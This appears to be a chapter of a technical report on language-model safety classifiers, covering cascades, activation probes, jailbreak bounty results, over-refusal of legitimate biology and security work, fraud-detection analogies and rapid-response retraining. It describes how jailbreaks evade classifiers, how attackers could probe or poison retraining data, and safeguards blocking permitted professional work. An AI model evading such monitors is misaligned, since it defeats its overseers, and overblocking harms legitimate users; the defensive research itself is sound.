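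Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers worried about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance even less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. It was the existing type of input classifier, with no special training for this task.

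The table compares the versions by how many high-risk vulnerabilities paid testers found, how much computing each version used relative to the first, and what share of live traffic it flagged. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Relative cost | Live traffic flagged |
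| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The improvement from the first row to the second is the best evidence of a gain from architecture alone. Both versions were trained on synthetic data made the same way, so the main change was in what the classifier could see. However, the old output classifier was a smaller model, so some of the improvement may have come from using a larger one to read the answers. The larger model is also why the cost rose by half.

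### A cheap first stage and a costlier second one

To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one, which makes the decision. Suppose the first stage passes on 10% of harmless traffic and 98% of attacks, and the second flags 0.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 95% of the attacks. The whole system then flags

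- 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05% of harmless traffic
- 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of attacks

A builder has to measure the second stage's rates on exchanges that the first stage passed on. These include the most suspicious-looking tenth of harmless traffic, where nearly all of the second stage's false alarms may fall. A classifier that flags 0.5% of that tenth might flag only 0.05% of all harmless traffic when it runs alone. A builder who measured 0.05% on ordinary traffic and multiplied it by 10% would expect the two stages together to flag 0.005%, but the real rate could still be 0.05%. In that case, the first stage saves money but doesn't prevent any false alarms.

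The builder can measure the rates at which the two stages flag harmless traffic on live traffic. The 98% and 95% catch rates can be measured only on attacks the builder already has, and some or all of those may be synthetic. If the first stage catches 60% of a new kind of real attack and the second catches 70% of what the first passes on, the system catches only 42% of it (0.6 × 0.7). The flag rate on live traffic would barely change.

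An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first-stage threshold has to favour recall. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to pass on the vast majority of attacks from their internal red teaming, which meant passing on about 10% of all traffic. Their first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second. The cost of the pair, relative to running the second stage on everything, was therefore about

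1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounted for three-quarters of that. The cascade as a whole was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, though a newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the cost threefold.

The final system replaces the first stage with a linear activation probe, which adds almost no computation because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already produced. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so relative compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the measured eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computation.

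The probe also contributes to the final decision. For exchanges it passes to the second classifier, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had never used for training. Pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, although all of them had trained on the same kind of data, so the probe and the classifier seem to make different mistakes. This gain too seems to come from architecture, especially since training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve it. The researchers chose the weights on the same 7,000 exchanges, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

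OpenAI has also used a staged design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6's version uses a fast classifier to flag conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then examines them. A first stage that detects topics sends every harmless biology question to the second stage, which takes a lot of compute. But it is probably harder to evade than one that detects signs of an attack, because the attacker has to hide the whole subject.

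### What the flag rate and the testing show

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of all queries, including any real attacks, so the false positive rate is slightly lower. Anthropic's announcement described the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 87% is less reliable because the 0.38% was based on very few refusals and a narrower constitution. Compared with the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design, which flagged 0.073%, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions flagged less than the final one.

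The robustness results come from an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Testers had found four such jailbreaks against the original design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

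These counts are too small to rank the versions with confidence. If the original design and the final system were equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable to the final system as 13 to 1 about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier, the equivalent figure is about one in four. The queries also aren't independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

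The researchers also changed the rules before testing the cascade, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants practice questions with marking schemes. Better-prepared testers should have made the later versions look worse, which strengthens the case for those versions, but the new questions could have made them look better or worse.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer all the questions in roughly as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable attempt by outside experts on the final system. Even so, the footnote is a good reason not to read too much into a bounty that nobody wins, because a determined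 attacker with expertise and software may have more in common with those experts than with the average participant.

### Who bears the false alarms

An average flag rate of 0.05% can be spread very unevenly across users. Suppose chemists send 1% of all messages and the classifier flags 3% of theirs. They then account for 0.03 of the 0.05 percentage points, and everyone else has a flag rate of about 0.02%. A chemist who sends 20 messages a day will be flagged on nearly half of all days, while anyone else who sends that many will be flagged about once every eight months.

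Real classifiers show the same tendency. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with, even though the probe and the classifiers each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Kramár and colleagues' probes also flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary requests. A builder should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for the professions whose work is closest to the harm.

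Error rates don't capture all of the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic listed penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, among the activities that the cybersecurity safeguards for its Fable 5 model are meant to block. It accepts that this is routine work for security professionals, but the classifier can't determine who has permission. Because the policy is to block penetration testing, blocking a tester who has permission doesn't count as a false positive.

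Anthropic also blocks some requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls these the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin means a lower threshold, which misses fewer attacks. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

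Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could start using it. Flagged queries went to Opus 5 instead of being refused. This makes a false alarm less harmful, which by the formula above justifies a lower threshold. The fallback did little for people who needed the stronger model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers.

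In August 2026 Anthropic released an update that reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To do this, it rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training examples from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but did not report how many attacks get through. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better recognition of harmless requests and how much from flagging fewer requests overall. Work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

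OpenAI takes a similar approach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. It often launches new models under stricter policies, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer legitimate ones than its predecessors. Those tests used deliberately difficult prompts and left out the external safeguards, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on live traffic. For a related model, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI warns that some high scores for resisting jailbreaks may simply reflect a tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

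### Different thresholds for vetted users

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question, and no threshold can separate them. Companies have therefore begun to vary safeguards according to who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathrubhumi's *Too dangerous for public?*.

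OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If those flags come from a classifier with many false alarms, a chemist who has triggered it a few times could also face a stricter model.

Relaxing the classifier for vetted users means relying more on the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused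 everything throughout, so a test of the complete system would not have revealed the problem.

Vetted users also need a threshold set using their own traffic. A biology laboratory's ordinary questions would set off far more flags than the public's, and tests on general traffic would not show how many.

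## What fraud detection shows about late and selective labels

Once a classifier is in use, its operator can start replacing the synthetic attacks in its training data with real ones. But real attacks need labels, and these tend to arrive late and mostly for traffic the classifier has already flagged. Card companies face both problems when they detect fraud.

### From payment to dispute

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner used. A card payment goes through these steps:

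1. **Authorisation.** The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status, and simple rules refuse payments that are obviously fraudulent.
2. **Scoring.** The system adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending, and a classifier scores the authorised payment.
3. **Investigation.** Investigators take the payments with the highest scores, phone the cardholders and label each payment as genuine or fraudulent. If they find a fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments.
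4. **Dispute.** Some cardholders later notice a charge they didn't make and report it.
5. **Default label.** If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the system labels it genuine.

Authorising a card payment takes a fraction of a second, but a correct fraud label can take weeks to arrive. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delays in a real system. Investigators blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. They blocked most of the rest within seven to ten days, but learned of some frauds only when cardholders reported them weeks later. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about the payments company Stripe, describes leaving the most recent 60 days out of the training data because disputes can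 take up to two months.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if label delay is unrelated to the classifier's decisions and the true labels, it makes a measured error rate out of date but not biased. The error rate becomes biased when either of them affects which labels arrive. In card fraud both do, because investigators label the transactions the classifier flagged and cardholders report only frauds.

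### Keeping the two kinds of label apart

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to use these labels on about 77 million online payments by European cardholders. Frauds made up 0.19% of the payments from 2013 and 0.24% of those from 2014–15. The researchers assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they measured how many of the 100 cards flagged each day had been defrauded. On days with fewer than 100 defrauded cards, even a perfect classifier would score below 100.

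Investigators' labels are recent but few, and they cover only suspicious payments. Late labels cover every payment but took seven days to arrive in this experiment. The researchers trained one random forest on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. They compared this with a single forest trained on all the labels. Every classifier was retrained daily.

| Labels used in training | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2013 | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | ROC-AUC, 2014–15 |
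| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Every correct label from the past week | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |

The last row shows an ideal that no real system could reach. The ideal system found four or five more defrauded cards per 100 than the classifier trained on late labels, which gives a rough idea of how much a week's delay reduces detection.

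Pooling the investigators' recent labels with the late labels was hardly better than leaving them out. The payments that investigators check and clear are hard negatives, which a classifier needs to rank the most suspicious payments correctly, but they made up a tiny share of the pooled data. Eight days of late labels from 2014–15 covered about 1.5 million payments, while investigators had checked only 700 cards in the most recent week. Each tree in the forest trained on all the frauds but only a random sample of the genuine payments, probably about one in 400, so very few of the cleared payments would have reached any one tree. Training a separate classifier on the investigators' labels guaranteed those labels half the weight in the combined prediction.

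The researchers also tried a standard correction for selective data, which gives less weight to examples that were more likely to be selected. This correction lowered the score of the classifier trained on investigators' labels from 32 to about 25. The payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be frauds, so the correction reduced the frauds' influence.

These results are good evidence for keeping the labels separate when the aim is to fill 100 daily alerts with real frauds. But a classifier could do well on that measure and still miss an entire kind of fraud if it found enough of the other kinds.

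### How a missed fraud becomes a harmless example

Researchers call labels selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues' work on bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person.

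In card fraud, selective labels can make a classifier's blind spot grow. Suppose a bank's customers make 900 genuine late-night gift-card purchases a month. The bank's original training data contain one month of these purchases and 100 correctly labelled frauds of the same kind, so the classifier gives each one a 10% chance of being fraud. Investigators check only payments scored above 15%, so they check none of these purchases.

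Thieves then make 300 of these purchases in the first month. They notice that the payments go through and make 600 in the second, much like the attackers that Sethi and Kantardzic describe. The amounts are small, and cardholders report only one fraud in ten. At the end of each month, the bank labels the unreported purchases genuine and retrains the classifier on all the data so far.

| Training data | Purchases so far | Real frauds | Labelled frauds | Classifier's estimate | Estimate with correct labels |
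| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| After one month | 2,200 | 400 | 130 | 5.9% | 18.2% |
| After two months | 3,700 | 1,000 | 190 | 5.1% | 27.0% |

With correct labels, the estimate would have passed 15% after the first month, and investigators would have started checking these purchases. Instead, the estimate fell by half while fraud rose to 40% of the purchases.

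Synthetic examples can break this loop if somebody thinks of that kind of fraud. Adding 500 synthetic gift-card frauds after the second month would raise the estimate to 16.4%. Investigators would then check the purchases and supply real labels.

The bank's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same mistakes. A better classifier that caught the gift-card frauds would appear to raise more false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a similar case on a real platform, where twenty accounts that were not yet on the list of known fraudsters turned out to have been deactivated, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. Counting such accounts as false alarms would have made the detector look less precise than it was.

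A high score can also mean only that a classifier agrees with past decisions. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated company, one task is to find couriers who steal orders. GPT-6 Astra followed the prompt's suggestion to use the company's past enforcement decisions as labels. Its classifier reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data, but that score was measured against the same enforcement labels. *Argo-Bench* calls these labels reliable "in one direction only". A courier with no record of theft may never have been investigated.

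### When the classifier blocks the payment

If a classifier blocks a payment outright, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Stripe warns businesses in its documentation that this makes it hard to judge a rule that allows payments they previously blocked.

One response is to assume that everything blocked was fraudulent. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this common practice on more than 500,000 real bank account applications. They retrained the classifier as new months of data came in, labelling every blocked application as fraud, and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. Over four rounds, the actual false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%. Training on wrongly blocked applications made the classifier block more like them, and the measured rate stayed at 5% because the validation data contained the same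 wrong labels.

Leaving blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem. Manapat describes how Stripe retrained a model a year later by the same method and got a much worse one, because the old model had blocked many of the frauds that the new one should have been trained on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the solution that full labels would give, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the classifier.

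Manapat's solution is to let a few payments through at random. In an invented example, a classifier scores 100,000 payments above the blocking threshold, and the company releases 5% of them. If 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, each represents 20 payments, so the classifier was right about roughly 80,000. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, then

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) ≈ 89%

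When the company retrains, it weights each released payment by one divided by its probability of release, which gives a weight of 20 in this example. The company can reduce its losses by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. It still has to accept some fraud, 4,000 cases in this example. The recall estimate also leaves out low-scoring frauds that nobody reported, so releasing blocked payments wouldn't have exposed the gift-card frauds.

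### What it costs to find missed fraud

To find those, investigators have to check some payments that look harmless. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that makes 1,000 investigations. Two features of a claim contributed to the risk of fraud, each with a weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the riskiest claim kept choosing claims with both features at their maximum, which revealed only the sum of the weights. Any two weights that added up to 2 fitted equally well, and the model settled on wrong ones. When the insurer chose claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, the model found the right weights.

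Exploring sacrificed little in this simulation because every claim had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested exploration on 12 million real card payments over 60 days in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, again with 100 checks a day. Using five of those checks on random payments gave significantly worse precision than using all 100 on the riskiest ones. This isn't surprising, because 300 random checks at a fraud rate of 0.2% would be expected to find less than one fraud.

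Carcillo and colleagues had more success with 1,000 random unchecked payments a day, all labelled genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. Labelling them took no work, and only about two in 1,000 labels would be wrong. But the bank in the gift-card example also assumed that unchecked payments were genuine, and average precision over 60 days may not reveal the harm this assumption does to the detection of one rare kind of fraud.

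Random audits have to be large to find a rare fraud. If the bank in the example processes a million payments a month, 1,000 random checks in the first month would find an average of 0.3 gift-card frauds. The bank would need about 10,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated much larger audits on real online payments. In this scheme, a company approves payments automatically only where random audits have shown that the risk is low enough, and people review the rest. People reviewed 27.0% of all payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. A company that audits too few payments lacks the evidence to automate much, but auditing too many takes up the time that automation saved. Even the best of these rates would require 2.3 million reviews a day for a service with 10 million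 daily exchanges.

Deng also proved that past audits can't guarantee a limit on current risk without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. Late labels make this worse because the evidence is older when it arrives.

Customer reports cost the bank much less, but they cover only frauds that people notice. To use them, the bank has to keep old records, correct the labels when disputes arrive and retrain. It can wait for more labels before training, but this delays training the classifier on new frauds.

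Nguyen and colleagues found a way to use the waiting time. More than 90% of the defrauded cards they studied had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. A classifier given the payments before and after a suspicious one did better than a classifier given only the earlier payments. This can help investigators find frauds that the first check missed, though only after the payment has gone through.

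### Simulated and generated fraud data

Banks rarely publish their records, so many researchers use synthetic ones. PaySim, a simulator from 2016, imitates a mobile-money service. Its designers fitted the simulated customers' behaviour to real transaction records, then added thieves who take over accounts, transfer the money and withdraw it. It preserves broad patterns in ordinary payments, but its thieves follow a script and don't learn what the detector misses.

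The Bank Account Fraud datasets, released in 2022, contain a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, generated from anonymised real ones, some of them fraudulent. The data also preserve some change over time. In the version that Deng used, the share of frauds rose from 1.0% in the first three months to 1.3% in the last three. Researchers can therefore use the data to study changing fraud, but they have to assume the label delays, because the data do not record when anyone discovered each fraud. Deng assumed a delay of one month.

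There is little direct evidence on how classifiers trained only on synthetic data perform on real payments. The closest recent test is probably Kuo and Motsch's, in which adding generated frauds to real ones modestly improved performance on real card payments. Carcillo and colleagues considered reliable synthetic card data very difficult to create because both frauds and genuine payments are diverse and change unpredictably.

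In one of *Argo-Bench*'s fraud tasks, the agents had to find 98 storefronts, which were exactly the ones where the simulator had inserted refunds. This made the search easier, and *Argo-Bench* does not claim that the successful methods would work on real fraud.

Pombal and colleagues showed the harm such a clue can do by adding two artificial features to real applications. These features made fraud easier to detect in one group of applicants during training but were useless in the test. The classifiers relied on them and failed to learn some of the useful patterns in the real data.

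Results on synthetic and real data can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the data being synthetic. When Deng assumed that fraud could change quickly, the scheme stopped automating decisions on three sets of real transactions but still automated 99% of decisions on the synthetic applications. The low fraud rate among those applications may explain the difference. Only 1.3% of them were fraudulent in the test period, so the company could have approved them all without exceeding Deng's 2% limit.

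### Misses that nobody reports

A language-model safeguard usually has no equivalent of the cardholder, since a user who gets forbidden help won't report it. A company that suffers a cyberattack may report the crime but will rarely know whether the attacker used a language model, let alone which one. Harm to users themselves is a partial exception, because they or their relatives may complain. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with selective labels, but other people can see a harmful post and report it, while nobody else reads a private conversation with a chatbot.

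Without any customer reports, the classifier's estimate in the gift-card example would have fallen to 4.5% after one month and 2.7% after two. An operator who trains on unflagged conversations as harmless examples risks the same result, even though assuming they are harmless is fairly safe for setting a threshold. Retraining on jailbreaks that the classifier has flagged doesn't solve the problem, since the training data still lacks the ones it missed.

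Safeguards have an advantage over fraud filters because a reviewer can read a blocked request and often judge whether it was harmful. The operator therefore doesn't have to release dangerous answers at random to find false alarms.

Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the first worked example, the safeguard missed 10 attacks among about a million unflagged exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 at random to find one. The operator will probably learn more about misses from red teaming, or from searching the logs for methods that have worked elsewhere.

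## Updating the classifier as real attacks arrive

Developers usually find real attacks a few at a time, through red teaming, complaints or log searches. Even a few dozen real examples can noticeably improve a classifier trained only on synthetic ones.

### What a few real examples add

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained activation probes on synthetic text to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. This target is broader than that of most harm classifiers because it includes conversations that aren't attacks, such as a patient asking about chest pain.

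GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. When the researchers asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes examples directly, certain words revealed which were which. So they had it describe pairs of situations first, then write a message for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. The resulting probe still relied on individual words in some cases. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

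The researchers tested the probes on six outside data sets, including medical notes, social media posts and harmful requests to chatbots. One of the six was also synthetic. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language-model baseline caught 55% but used far more compute.

Both figures are probably too high for real traffic. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so a probe that learnt GPT-4o's labelling quirks would score higher on the test by repeating them.

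The researchers also balanced each test set so that half the conversations were high-stakes, which makes precision look much higher. With 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, 98% of flags would be correct on a balanced set. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of flags would be correct.

Four of the data sets had separate development examples, which the researchers could add to the training data. Adding 32 of them, half high-stakes, clearly raised the average ROC-AUC. With more of these examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. Training on synthetic and real examples together also beat training on the real ones alone, by a wide margin when there were few real examples and a smaller one when there were 256.

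Probes trained on the synthetic data first and the real examples afterwards did slightly better than probes trained on a mixture. In the mixture, the researchers repeated each real example five times, but 32 examples repeated five times still make up only 2% of the training set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had a similar problem when they pooled the few labels from investigators with millions that arrived late.

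These results support keeping the synthetic data after real examples arrive. But McKenzie and colleagues reported the gains only as ROC-AUC, which can rise without improving recall at a low false positive rate. The added examples also came from the same data sets as the test examples, so the experiment shows the benefit of training on the kind of traffic a classifier will receive but provides little evidence about attacks that appear later.

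### Turning one attack into a thousand

A builder who has seen a new attack only once can have a language model write variants of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as part of an alternative to building an unbeatable classifier. The operator accepts that some jailbreaks will get through and tries to block each type soon after first seeing it.

Their best method works as follows:

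1. Give a language model one successful jailbreak and have it summarise the strategy.
2. Have it write a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request, and repeat this until there are about 1,000 variants.
3. Fine-tune the input classifier on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses as much as it did before.

The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. Updated with one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants, such as ones with an extra disguise, by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the generated examples. Across both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, compared with about 1.3% when it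 trained on the full set of generated variants.

Every method the researchers tried increased refusals of harmless requests, though fine-tuning did so only slightly. That increase may be larger on prompts from other sources, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. The researchers also chose the attacks in advance, so nobody tried to get past the updated classifier.

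Some of the variants weren't attacks. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb but instead wrote a request for a device that warns the neighbours in an emergency. Variants therefore need the same label checks as any other synthetic data.

Peng and colleagues note that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges. If a single answer can do serious damage, blocking the next one comes too late. Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attack, which is difficult when nobody reports it.

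Companies now use this method on live traffic. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include it, and warns that attackers can tamper with the data such a system retrains on.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated successor at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise harmful requests, the models apply the disguise to harmless requests too. If it is a new kind of harm, such as helping people gamble, all the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, such as advice against gambling.

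Another program checks the labels and adjusts the mix of examples according to the current classifier's mistakes. A classifier that mostly misses the new threat, for example, needs different examples from one that flags everything on the subject.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Sangfor's staff had previously handled three or four a month, about half that rate. This is good evidence that updates can be fast, but Sangfor's staff helped write the paper, and attackers might still get past a new version that passes its tests.

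### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Both of these systems need someone or something to identify the new attacks. Self-training could reduce this work by having the classifier label new traffic and then train on those labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this on data from February to December 2023.

The data contain 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using 76 prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. They then attached a different harmful request to each.

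A classifier trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it every week on its own labels raised the detection rate to 99.7%, the same as retraining it every week with people labelling all the data.

This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new ones were similar enough to earlier ones that the classifier labeled nearly all of them correctly. The simulation probably made this easier, since it built 3,000 attacks from 76 prompts, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average with only the harmful request changed.

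Self-training was much less reliable in other set-ups. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
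| One month, retraining only on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0 | 97.8 | not tested |
| One month, retraining only a final layer on a frozen model | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

In the last four rows, the classifier did slightly worse after training on its own labels than it did without updates. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, and the margin of error for the fixed classifier in the main experiment was two percentage points, so the small losses may be due to chance. But human labels worked well wherever the researchers tried them, which suggests the self-labels caused the losses.

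### When self-training reinforces mistakes

Suppose attackers send 1,000 messages of a new kind. If the classifier catches 950, retraining it on its own labels will probably help it catch the rest. If it catches only 200, retraining teaches it that the other 800 are harmless. It then misses more of these attacks, as the bank's classifier did in the gift-card example.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to get past it. Self-training relies heavily on this assumption, because an attacker who tests messages against the classifier will send the ones it scores as harmless, and nearly all of those attacks will enter the training data with the wrong label. Piet and colleagues also considered only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and assumed that the correct label for a message never changes, which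 isn't true when an operator rewrites its policy.

When attacks are rare, most of the messages a classifier labels as attacks can also be false alarms. About one in six prompts in the data was a jailbreak, so with 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the classifier would correctly label roughly 3,890 jailbreaks and mislabel only 20 harmless prompts. At the 0.01% base rate of the first worked example, with the same recall and false positive rate, ten of every eleven messages added to the training data as attacks would be harmless. A person or a stronger model therefore needs to check the flagged messages before they are used for self-training on ordinary traffic.

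Piet and colleagues built a second monitor to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks by what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. It starts with exchanges in which a moderation program has judged the model's answer harmful. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the monitor combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor treats the surrounding text as a reusable jailbreak.

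On the 2023 data, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained classifier did better on that data, but not on two types of automated attack that neither system had seen. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, while the monitor caught 51% and 79%. If attacks like these had appeared in live traffic, self-training would have labelled most of them harmless.

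The monitor can't replace the classifier, because it acts only after the model has answered. It also misses jailbreaks that work for only one request and harmful answers disguised well enough to get past the moderation program. A 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic retraining, but the monitor could give analysts a list of suspicious prompts to check.

### Noticing change without labels

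An operator can look for concept drift without labels by comparing recent traffic with older traffic. The simplest detectors track properties of the inputs, such as length or vocabulary. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that these raise many false alarms, because most changes in traffic have no effect on a classifier's accuracy. A popular news story, for example, can change the vocabulary overnight.

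Sethi and Kantardzic first developed a method that tracks how many inputs fall into the region where a classifier is uncertain or, for a set of classifiers, where they disagree. A rise suggests that the traffic has changed in a way that matters for classification. However, an attacker who has studied the classifier can avoid this region by sending only messages that it confidently scores as harmless. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore designed a set of classifiers to deal with such attackers. In simulated attacks, it detected the change in traffic and needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

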